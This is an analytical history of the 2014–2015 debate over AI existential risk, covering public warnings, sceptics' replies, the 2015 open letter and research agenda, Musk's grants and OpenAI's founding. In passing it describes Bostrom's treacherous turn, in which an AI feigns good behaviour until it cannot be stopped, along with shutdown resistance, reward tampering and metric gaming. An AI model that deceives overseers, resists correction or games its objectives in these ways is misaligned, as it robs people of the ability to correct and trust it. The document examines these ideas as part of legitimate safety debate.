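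Readers of the internet forum Yudkowsky had founded saw this problem within days. One asked whether DeepMind would get its intellectual property back if Google ignored the board. Another wouldn't count on legal enforcement against Google's many lawyers, but thought the board might still make a great difference if it got Page or his co-founder, Sergey Brin, personally involved. A third expected the board to deal with privacy and robot safety and never discuss extinction. A reader who asked Legg for a follow-up to his 2011 interview learned that DeepMind was not talking to the media. The board first met in August 2015.

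Some machine-learning researchers thought the ethics board was premature. One told Re/code that it smacked of "self-aggrandizement", and that the field was "a hell of a long way" from needing to worry about the ethics of AI. The remark resembles LeCun's complaint about Vicarious. A company that says its work is powerful enough to need special oversight is also advertising that power, and DeepMind's results on Atari games were weak evidence for it.

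The researcher's argument about ethics in general was weaker. A forum reader objected that AI systems already flew planes, drove trains and piloted drones armed with missiles. Another replied that a program adjusting a wing flap to hold a course raises no interesting ethical question, unlike an armed drone that can open fire without a human decision.

The same reader also gave an example closer to Google's business. A route planner that serves a whole city can't just find the fastest road for each driver, because its advice changes the traffic. It might send some drivers down a more congested street to let an ambulance through. Each driver still gets only a suggestion, as with Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless tool, but the choice of routes now trades one person's time against another's life. A board could have usefully discussed such a case in 2014, whatever its members thought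 about AGI.

### Who was competent to judge the danger

The longest argument on the forum was about expertise. It began when a reader listed Google's recent purchases, from robots to DeepMind, and asked whether anyone had had "a polite word with them" about not killing everyone by accident.

Several replies were hopeful. Legg and Tallinn knew the risk argument well and would presumably raise it with their new colleagues. Google's Peter Norvig had co-written a textbook that cites Yudkowsky and Omohundro on the subject. Some Google employees read the forum, although one reader doubted that anyone below the top of the company could change its direction. Another thought that buying AGI start-ups and putting their programmers on self-driving cars would be a good way to delay a dangerous machine.

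A sceptic then asked why outsiders thought they understood the risks and solutions better than the engineers did, and whether they thought they knew more about AI or were better at choosing experts.

One reader proposed that Google free some of its best people to spend two weeks talking full-time with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Each would then write a report on whether the company should accept the Institute's position, ignore it or continue the discussion, and the Institute could comment on the drafts. This would at least have given outsiders the judgement of capable people with no prior commitment.

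The sceptic compared the proposal to asking the physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to spend two weeks with a self-taught man who claimed that their new collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He argued that society can't work that way because there are too many such claims. He also argued that if a risk is real, the most accomplished people in the field are the most likely to notice it.

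The comparison helps the other side more than he intended. The first reader pointed out that physicists did review the collider's safety, and wished that somebody would do the same for AI. Those reviews could also draw on evidence that AI researchers lack. For billions of years, cosmic rays have hit the Earth with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it.

The sceptic's better argument was an analogy with nuclear reactors. Several teams are designing the first nuclear power stations, and one warns that any reactor will explode like a bomb unless it has an extremely fast and reliable control system. But every other team's reactor slows its own reaction as it heats up, so it can't explode that way. The warning is true only of the worried team's design, which lacks this property.

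Yudkowsky had planned for years to build a machine that rewrites itself in pursuit of a fixed goal, and much of the Institute's work assumed such a machine. Google's networks for speech and photographs had no goals of that kind. But the reactor argument depends on somebody having inspected the other designs, and in 2014 nobody had a design for AGI to inspect. DeepMind's most promising program learned to maximise a score.

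The reader who had proposed the two weeks of talks couldn't see how the Institute could be right about the danger while the people who eventually built AGI missed it. He considered three explanations: people might come across the argument only by luck, seeing the danger might take more intelligence than building the machine, or the argument might be so complicated that only somebody who studied the risk deliberately would put it together in time. He found all three unlikely and asked whether he had overlooked another.

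He had overlooked DeepMind's founders. People can understand the argument, take it seriously and still build AI, because they expect someone else to build it less carefully if they don't. Legg already considered AI the greatest risk of the century when DeepMind was about a year old, and he kept trying to build AGI.

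## The public alarm of 2014 and the researchers' replies

Three months after Google bought DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking signed a warning about superhuman machines. Elon Musk and Bill Gates gave similar warnings over the next nine months. None of the three was an AI researcher, but their fame brought the risk argument to newspapers and television, and researchers who had rarely discussed it in public began to criticize it.

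### Hawking's article with three colleagues

Hawking wrote an article with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Huffington Post published it online in April 2014, and the Independent, a British newspaper, printed a version in May. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) began *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* with a new film about a superintelligent machine. They warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

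They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a superhuman machine could keep improving its own design, as I. J. Good had said. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers and manipulate political leaders. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all".

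They compared humanity to someone who hears from an advanced alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and tells it to call when it gets here. The timescale is fair, since many experts did expect human-level machines within decades. But the aliens exist and have said they are coming, whereas the argument from physics shows only that something better than a brain is possible. The article's examples of progress, such as Watson, Siri and self-driving cars, were all built for narrow tasks.

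The four scientists also complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem. They named Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) as one of these institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on its advisory board, according to a Cambridge announcement (Moss, 2014), so the three were partly appealing for their own cause.

### Bostrom on the speed of a takeoff

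Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and gave the fullest version of the argument so far. To his earlier theses about goals, Bostrom added an analysis of how quickly a machine might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He wrote the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the system, whether by people or by the machine itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that work each further gain requires.

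In an invented example, engineers supply 10 units of design work a year, and the machine supplies a number of units equal to its intelligence level, which starts at 1. Each extra point of intelligence takes 10 units of work. At first the machine improves by (10 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1.1 points a year, almost entirely because of the engineers. After about six years it reaches 10 points and does as much of the work as they do, a moment Bostrom calls the crossover. It then takes 17 more years to reach 100 points. If recalcitrance fell at the crossover from 10 units of work per point to 1, reaching 100 would take only about 20 more months.

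A machine can therefore take over its own improvement without any explosion. Bostrom expected an explosion mainly because he thought recalcitrance might be low at about the human level. If a single missing idea was holding the software back, the machine could jump well past human ability once somebody found that idea. By then there might be enough cheap computers to run the program much faster or in many copies at once, which he called a hardware overhang. A machine that understood what it read could also quickly absorb much of what people have written.

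In 2014 nobody could measure recalcitrance for a machine near human level, and there was no unit of intelligence to measure it in. The fraction is closer to a definition than to a law of nature, since anyone who knows how much work was done and how much improvement resulted can calculate recalcitrance afterwards, whatever happened. It is useful for identifying where people disagree. For example, when Shane Legg said that extra computing power might bring sharply diminishing gains, he was describing a case in which recalcitrance rises.

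### What Musk said

On 17 June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to watch the field rather than to make money, Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk*. He mentioned the *Terminator* films. When the interviewers asked which dangers anyone could do something about, he answered "I don't know", according to the extract in the forum post *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. He also said that AI would chase people to Mars "pretty quickly". Demis Hassabis had told him something similar over lunch about two years earlier.

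A reader of that post objected that DeepMind was doing standard AI, not safety engineering, so an investor's good intentions did not change the effect of his money. A stake can give an investor information, and perhaps some influence, but it also funds the work he fears. Musk's stake in DeepMind had already ended when Google bought the company in January.

In August, after reading Bostrom's book, Musk wrote on Twitter that "we need to be super careful" with AI (Newcomb, 2014, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*). He called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted by Bednar from the Washington Post).

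Musk gave his most specific example at a Vanity Fair conference in October. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) describes him imagining a program that improves itself to get rid of spam and concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, who are the source of it. A real spam filter of the time adjusted some weights and produced a score. To become dangerous in the way Musk described, it would also need at least the ability to plan, to act outside the mailbox and to rewrite its own program. The example illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to a terrible plan, but it has little bearing on the filters that existed.

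At MIT on 24 October, an audience member asked Elon Musk about AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him guessing that it was humanity's biggest existential threat and saying he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He then compared AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure he can control it. Kedmey (2014) put the demon in the headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, though the proposal for oversight was newer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, Musk also said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

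In November a comment by Musk appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss large questions, and soon disappeared. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, another forum post, preserves the text. Musk wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing, and that he didn't mean narrow AI. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He added that the leading companies recognised the danger and believed they could keep bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet, but wrote, "That remains to be seen". Some readers suspected an impostor. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he had written the text, but as an email to Edge's founder, John Brockman, and not for publication.

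Musk evidently believed this, since he didn't write it for the public and had been arguing about the danger privately with Larry Page. But he asked readers to trust knowledge they couldn't check. By then DeepMind had published the Atari player and, in October 2014, the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory that learned from examples to copy and sort short lists of numbers. Neither suggests that a superintelligence was five years away. Musk also described the pace as close to exponential without citing any measurement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) explained that most parts of AI had no data from which to draw such a curve. Musk's dates were unusually early even among people worried about AI.

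One forum reader with a technical background dismissed the comment because DeepMind's methods were narrow. Another replied that DeepMind's learning programs were already general in the range of problems they could learn, so if they were also easy to control, this was evidence that AGI would be easier to control than people had feared. This argument is too optimistic. The Atari player was easy to control because it could only move a joystick, and a more capable machine would not have that limit.

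### Hawking's interview and Gates's remark

Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed and spoke through a computer, went further in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", he said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He explained in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) that a fully intelligent machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. He also said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, and he had just received a new version of his own speech system with software that predicted words.

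Bill Gates gave his view on 28 January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quotes him in full. He expected machines first to do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He expected them to become intelligent enough to cause concern "a few decades after that". He agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. But a week earlier he had said he wasn't trying to stop or slow anything down.

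Gates and Musk agreed that there was a danger but differed by decades on when it would come, and Musk wanted government oversight, which Gates had not asked for. Their warnings were also not independent of each other. The Fiscal Times (2015) traced Gates's concern through Musk to Bostrom. Scientific American presented Hawking, Musk and Gates as all responding to an initiative by Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. That account fits the record badly, because Hawking was answering a question about his speech system and Gates was answering strangers on Reddit. Still, a reader who treated the three men's warnings as separate assessments of the evidence would have counted Bostrom's argument more than once.

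### Whether it was too early to study the problem

Andrew Ng, by then Baidu's chief scientist, told a conference in March 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs machines were likely to take much sooner. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thought malevolent AI was at least a few hundred years away. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of components on a chip.

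MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom relied on Moore's law or expected human-level AI within about 20 years. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most cited AI authors had given median dates of 2024 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI, 2050 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. MIRI's staff and Bostrom put more weight on later years than those respondents did. They wanted to start early because they expected preparing for the safety problem to take several decades.

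If the preparation takes 30 years and starts in 2015, it will finish in 2045. On the cited authors' median dates, there is nearly an even chance that the machine will have arrived by then. Few of those authors replied, so their dates may not be typical. But only someone very sure of Ng's "hundreds of years" would see no reason to start earlier.

Ng had a stronger point when he said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Legg had said much the same in 2011, and MIRI's research was mostly mathematics about idealised reasoning machines, which nobody could yet apply to a neural network. Russell had the better answer. In a passage from his reply on Edge, quoted by Bostrom's Oxford institute, FHI, he argued that engineers would need to align even "relatively unintelligent AI systems" with human values if those systems worked among people. Researchers could start with a household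 robot instead of guessing what a superintelligence would look like.

### Whether machines have intentions

In a November 2014 essay on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics, Brooks argued that people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with the far larger job of building a machine that has intentions. A deep network could tell whether a picture showed a cat without understanding what a cat was. He wrote that with great luck researchers might build a machine with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. A machine that meant harm would also have to understand human goals and behaviour.

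In "Mistaking Performance for Competence", a later essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Brooks warned against assuming that a machine that performs a task has the broad ability of a person who can do the same. Alex Krizhevsky's ImageNet network illustrates his point. Someone who can name a hundred breeds of dog also knows that dogs eat and bark, but the network had no such knowledge.

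The philosopher John Searle objected on more general grounds in the New York Review of Books that October. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a blogger's survey of the sceptics, describes Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which somebody who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that a computer can handle symbols cleverly without understanding anything. He argued that a computer with no beliefs or desires can't have a motive to kill anybody.

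Russell answered that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without wanting anything in Searle's sense. The danger, if there is one, depends on which actions a machine selects and how well they work.

This deals with Searle's objection better than with Brooks's. Brooks was right that the image and speech networks of 2014 did not choose actions, and that people read too much into them. But a programmer can give a machine a goal without waiting for one to emerge. Another writer in MIRI's selection distinguished between machines told to remove broken widgets from a conveyor belt, machines told to educate a worker who had lost his job, and machines told to "survive, reproduce, and improve". He expected engineers to learn eventually how to build all three. Since 2013, DeepMind's Atari player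 had been choosing its own moves to raise a score. It was far less capable than a lizard in most respects, so it did not refute Brooks's forecast, but it had something that worked like a goal.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's laboratory, argued in these years that intelligence and the desire for power are separate. Evolution gave people drives such as jealousy and the urge to dominate, and he saw no reason for engineers to build them into machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point on Edge, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thought people who feared AI were projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence.

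MIRI agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but denied that this was reassuring. It argued, following Bostrom, that almost any goal, even calculating digits of pi, gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to protect that goal from change. MIRI gave the same answer to Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who had asked on Edge what a machine would gain by making itself unalterable.

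Russell gave a mathematical version of the argument. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective places no limit on them.

A hypothetical program supplies a town with 1,000 cubic metres of water a day at the lowest cost. River water costs 2 pence per cubic metre to pump, and reservoir water costs 5. The program takes all 1,000 from the river, for £20. Fish start to die if the town takes more than 400, but the objective doesn't include fish. If somebody adds a limit of 400, the program takes the full 400 from the river and 600 from the reservoir, for £38. It would still not account for anything else nobody had thought to include, such as the reservoir's birds.

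The program has no drive to dominate the fish, so LeCun's objection doesn't apply to it. But the town can correct the mistake the next morning. The harm Russell described becomes irreversible only if the system can act widely before anyone notices, or can resist the correction. Russell, like Omohundro, expected a sufficiently capable system to protect itself. LeCun doubted this, and nobody could yet test it. MIRI's statement that taking over the world is a good idea for almost any goal is stronger than the pi example supports. A machine whose goal was to pump today's water and then stop would gain much less from taking over the world, and MIRI itself referred readers to Bostrom's book for goals with an upper limit.

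### Whether the talk of AI hides the people behind it

Musk had sent his comment in response to a talk by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer who worked for Microsoft. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that the algorithms were useful but that the story of a new kind of being was false and harmful. He said that overpromising leads to disappointment, which damages careers and start-ups every few years, but he was more concerned about what the story hides in the present.

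Lanier's main example was machine translation. The programs copy phrases from millions of human translators and need new examples every day because slang and the news change. Yet companies give these services a name or a face, as though an independent mind were doing the work. The translators are still needed but earn less, while the profit goes to whoever runs the computers. He compared this to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god but actually serve the priests.

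He also argued that nobody can tell how far a recommendation system measures people's taste and how far it shapes that taste. If a service recommends one film to everybody and most of them watch it, its records will show that the film is popular. A fair comparison would need people who had never seen the recommendations, and hardly any were left.

Lanier asked his audience to imagine cheap printed drones that kill people. He thought it hardly mattered whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an AI sent them out, because the harm comes from the drones, and society would have to control those in any case. He saw blaming an imaginary algorithm as a way of avoiding that political problem.

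MIRI answered that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their hands rather than their intelligence. A good planner that couldn't get drones would look for other means, such as money or people willing to follow its instructions. MIRI also gave the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated software nearly bankrupted it faster than any person could have reacted. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012. But that example also supports Lanier, because the software was faulty and not at all intelligent, and it did the damage because the firm had connected it directly to the stock market.

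Lanier's complaint about translators is compatible with the risk argument, since a company could take people's work without paying for it and use it to build a dangerous machine. His charge that the fear of AI draws attention away from present harms is harder to assess. By MIRI's own account, only a handful of people worked on the safety of advanced AI in 2014, so the fear can't have drawn many researchers away from other work, though it did get a lot of newspaper coverage.

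### Whether people would keep control

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, which Paul Allen had founded. In December 2014 he published an essay arguing that fears of AI rest on confusing intelligence with autonomy. He compared AI to a calculator, which does arithmetic better than its owner but never starts a calculation for its own purposes. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had led the AAAI panel of 2009, said in a video the following month that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of intelligent machines, because people would be proactive in how they used them. The press reported this alongside Gates's remark, so a founder of Microsoft and one of its most senior researchers appeared to disagree in the same week.

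Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, but he admitted that autonomous programs already existed. A computer virus spreads without anyone's approval, and he found it less worrying only because it isn't intelligent. Nothing prevents engineers from combining intelligence with autonomy, and Google was already trying to do so with its self-driving cars.

Horvitz's forecast was more about people than machines. Bostrom's book contains the most serious reply, an idea he calls the treacherous turn. A machine with bad goals that is still weak, but intelligent enough to understand its position, has a reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise change it or switch it off. After years of good behaviour they would give it more power, and it would act on its real goals only once nobody could stop it.

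The idea is weak as evidence because it fits both good and bad behaviour. It also requires a machine that can deceive people reliably while still too weak to do much else. Machines that improved gradually would probably make clumsy attempts at deception first, which a careful developer could catch. Horvitz's confidence therefore depended on developers looking for these attempts and stopping when they found them, even with a competitor close behind.

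Russell didn't want governments to regulate basic research, and wrote that "No one in the field" was calling for such regulation. Musk's remarks at MIT didn't contradict this, since Musk wasn't in the field. Russell wanted to change the field's aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He noted that fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their job.

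### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Brooks had suggested that the gap between an impossibility and its solution was centuries. Russell answered in his Edge reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", that it might sometimes be hours, and gave an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

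Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy, but he had a good reason for what he said. Experimenters could release energy by hitting a lithium nucleus with a proton, but nearly all the protons missed, so they used far more energy than they released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which nuclei don't repel because they have no electric charge, in a material where each split nucleus releases more neutrons. If every split causes two more, the number of splits doubles each round, and the eightieth round alone splits about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

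The comparison is a good reply to an argument based on existing methods. Brooks and Ng knew what deep networks could do in 2014, and Rutherford knew what proton beams could do, but that knowledge didn't rule out a method nobody had thought of. The comparison also shows that a layperson couldn't settle the question by asking an eminent expert. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, had long expected people to release the atom's energy one day, and H. G. Wells had based a novel about atomic bombs on Soddy's work.

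However, Russell chose a case in which the sceptic was famously wrong. Optimists about AI have been famously wrong too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. One anecdote on each side is weak evidence of how often confident experts are right.

The state of knowledge was different too. Physicists in 1933 had measured how much energy nuclei release, and disagreed only about whether anybody could extract it on a useful scale. The human brain is similar evidence that human-level intelligence is possible, but nothing comparable existed for an intelligence explosion. Finally, only Szilard's idea came within a day. He didn't demonstrate that uranium releases the neutrons he needed until March 1939, and the first bomb took another six years and an enormous secret project. Russell wrote that none of this proved AI would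 end the world, but he thought people could take a risk seriously without waiting for proof.

### Who had an interest in the answer

Most of the people in the dispute worked for, advised or had invested in organisations that its outcome could affect.

| Person | View of the danger, 2014 to 2015 | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Serious within five to ten years | Investor in Vicarious and formerly in DeepMind; adviser to CSER |
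| Gates | Serious some decades later | Co-founder of Microsoft |
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark | Serious, at no stated date | Advisers to CSER |
| Ng | Too distant to work on | Baidu |
| LeCun | Machines won't seek power unless people make them | Facebook |
| Brooks | Centuries away | Founder of Rethink Robotics |
| Lanier | A myth that hides present harms | Microsoft; earlier, a company that Google bought |
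| Etzioni | Confuses intelligence with autonomy | Institute that Paul Allen funded |
| Horvitz | People will keep control | Microsoft |

*Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, mentions that Musk sits on CSER's board. Lanier told his audience about the company Google had bought and said the digital economy had been great to him.

Knowing who paid someone did little to predict what he would say about the danger, and did not show whether he was right. Three people with ties to Microsoft held three different views. Company researchers had a reason to play the danger down to protect their employers, since public fear could lead to regulation. But a company can also gain from claims that its work is dangerously powerful, as critics of DeepMind's ethics board had pointed out. The institutes that warned of the danger needed donors who believed in it, although many of their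 staff could have earned more in industry.

### Dietterich and Horvitz on nearer risks

Horvitz took a more detailed position with Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University who was then president of AAAI. They published a short essay online in January 2015 and a fuller one, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that October. The later version lists five kinds of risk that need work whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence:

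- Bugs. A programming error matters more when the software controls a car or helps a surgeon.
- Cyberattacks. An attacker could take over an AI system, or feed it false data.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice". A system could do what its user literally said and not what the user meant.
- Shared autonomy. A car that drives itself most of the time may hand control to a driver who isn't paying attention.
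- Social and economic effects. Machines could replace workers and widen inequality.

Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that a machine could suddenly improve itself without limit, because the idea conflicts with what computer scientists know about the difficulty of learning and reasoning. In many planning problems, for example, each extra step doubles the number of plans to check. A computer 1,000 times faster can then look only about ten steps further ahead, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise steeply. But this limit applies to programs that check every plan, which good programs avoid doing. Chess programs ignore most possible moves and still beat every human player. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that self-improvement might bring large jumps in ability and wanted researchers to study the possibility.

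Their example of the Sorcerer's Apprentice is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A car that took this literally might drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger everyone on the road. Russell used the same story in his argument about variables that the objective leaves out. He and Horvitz disagreed about how badly such misunderstandings could end, but both wanted engineers to build machines that could work out what people had left unsaid.

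## From argument to organisations in 2015, and what later court records showed

Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich and Elon Musk attended the first conference of Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. By the end of the year Musk had paid for a research programme on AI safety and co-founded OpenAI, a laboratory meant to compete with Google.

### The Puerto Rico meeting

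Roughly 70 people came. The organisers invited no reporters and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). The institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of the participants' biographies, lists at least 11 people from Google. All three founders of DeepMind attended, as did Ilya Sutskever. Google also sent a public policy manager, an employee who was helping to write the company's "vision and strategy for artificial intelligence", and its general counsel, Kent Walker. Both founders of Vicarious came. Apparently nobody came from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM or Baidu.

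Demis Hassabis's entry in the booklet describes him as a Google vice president who "leads Google's general AI efforts". It doesn't define "general AI", but it is much better evidence of work on AGI than the second-hand talk of an "AGI team" in 2011.

Anthony Aguirre, another founder of the Institute, remembered the mood as friendly. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another", he says in Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*. He must have meant competition to release powerful systems, because companies had already bid against one another for Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2012.

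### The open letter

The Institute published an open letter within days of the conference. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports more than 70 signatories, and thousands of people signed later. The letter's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories wanted research on making AI useful to society as well as more capable, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

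The letter never mentions superintelligence, extinction or an intelligence explosion. It gives no date for human-level machines and doesn't call for regulation or a pause. This probably explains why people with otherwise very different views could sign it. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Hawking and Musk. Hinton and Peter Norvig signed from Google, Eric Horvitz from Microsoft and Guruduth Banavar from IBM. The Institute's list of prominent signatories has nobody from Baidu, where Andrew Ng worked.

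A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a person thought of the danger. Someone who expected superintelligence in 300 years could still sign, because self-driving cars also need to do what people want. Bart Selman, who helped with the letter, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that machines taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about software that reaches a goal in an unexpected way, or a mortgage company's program that digs too deeply into an applicant's data. He wanted the letter to calm the press, but several news organisations reported it as a warning about the end of humanity.

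Musk also took the letter as a warning. On 15 January he promised $10 million for research, citing the letter and saying that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed. He and Selman had both signed the letter but drew nearly opposite conclusions about how worried its signatories were.

### The research agenda

The longer document attached to the letter was more open about long-term dangers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version, divide the technical work into four problems:

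- Verification: did the engineers build the system correctly?
- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can an outsider manipulate it?
- Control: if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?

The first two are easy to confuse. Verification means proving that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements. Such a proof can be correct and still not help, if the real world breaks the assumptions or somebody wrote down the wrong requirements.

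The agenda's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Suppose it scores a point per gram and the floor has 50 grams of dirt. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 50, but one that then dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up again, four times over, scores 250. Engineers could prove that the second robot meets its requirement better than the first, even though the requirement should have been a clean floor.

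Russell and his co-authors then apply the same four headings to machines that learn as broadly as people do. A very capable system that learns from rewards might take control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Ng had written a paper on this method with Russell in 2000, which somewhat undercuts Ng's remark in 2015 that nobody could yet do anything productive about the problem.

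The agenda's section on control discusses Steve Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. It recommends research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals. The section ends with the intelligence explosion and quotes the 2009 AAAI panel, which reported overall scepticism about one.

Russell and his co-authors compared research funding to home insurance to justify spending money on something so uncertain. Insurance is worth buying even though most houses never burn down, and this argument is good enough to support the modest investment they were asking for. However, insurers know how often houses burn down, and a policy pays out if one does, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how likely the danger was or whether research would reduce it.

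### How Musk's money was spent

The Future of Life Institute asked for proposals and received nearly 300. On 1 July it announced grants of about $7 million for 37 projects (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Roughly $6 million came from Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky's charity evaluator. The Institute kept Musk's other $4 million for later.

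Several projects, including Russell's, explored how a machine could learn what people value. Dietterich received a grant to study how a learning system can recognise situations its designers had not anticipated. Other grants covered autonomous weapons and the economy, and about £1 million went to policy and technical research at Oxford and Cambridge, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). One grant went to Benja Fallenstein at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had advised donors not to support the institute.

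Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of the process. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, helped review the applications. Musk had required the Institute to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects awkward. If a quarter of the first year's money went to one-year projects, $500,000 would go unused in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to get around this, and persuaded many applicants to spread their work over more time.

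The grants were small, averaging about $190,000 for up to three years. Google had paid about 90 times as much for DeepMind as all 37 projects received together. The Institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The first large programme of AI safety grants therefore funded comparatively little work on the methods that Google, Facebook and Baidu were spending the most on.

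### The founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a California firm that invests in very young companies. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the following month he called for governments to regulate it.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some kind of non-profit. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation".

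Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people and try to create the first general AI, with safety as a main requirement. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, and Sutskever left Google to become research director. Peter Thiel was among the donors, so he and Musk, both early investors in DeepMind, were now funding its competitor. The announcement accurately described the founders' worry that AI could do great harm, but it left out much of what they had told one another.

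| Subject | Announcement, December 2015 | Private emails, 2015 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | No competitor named | Altman wants somebody to get there before Google |
| Goal | To advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity | Altman: to create the first general AI |
| Control | AI spread as broadly and evenly as possible | Altman: a foundation owns the technology, and five people decide unclear cases |
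| Publication | Researchers encouraged to publish, patents shared | Sutskever: share less of the science as AI gets closer |
| Money | $1 billion committed | Musk: a goal of $100 million would sound hopeless, so announce $1 billion |

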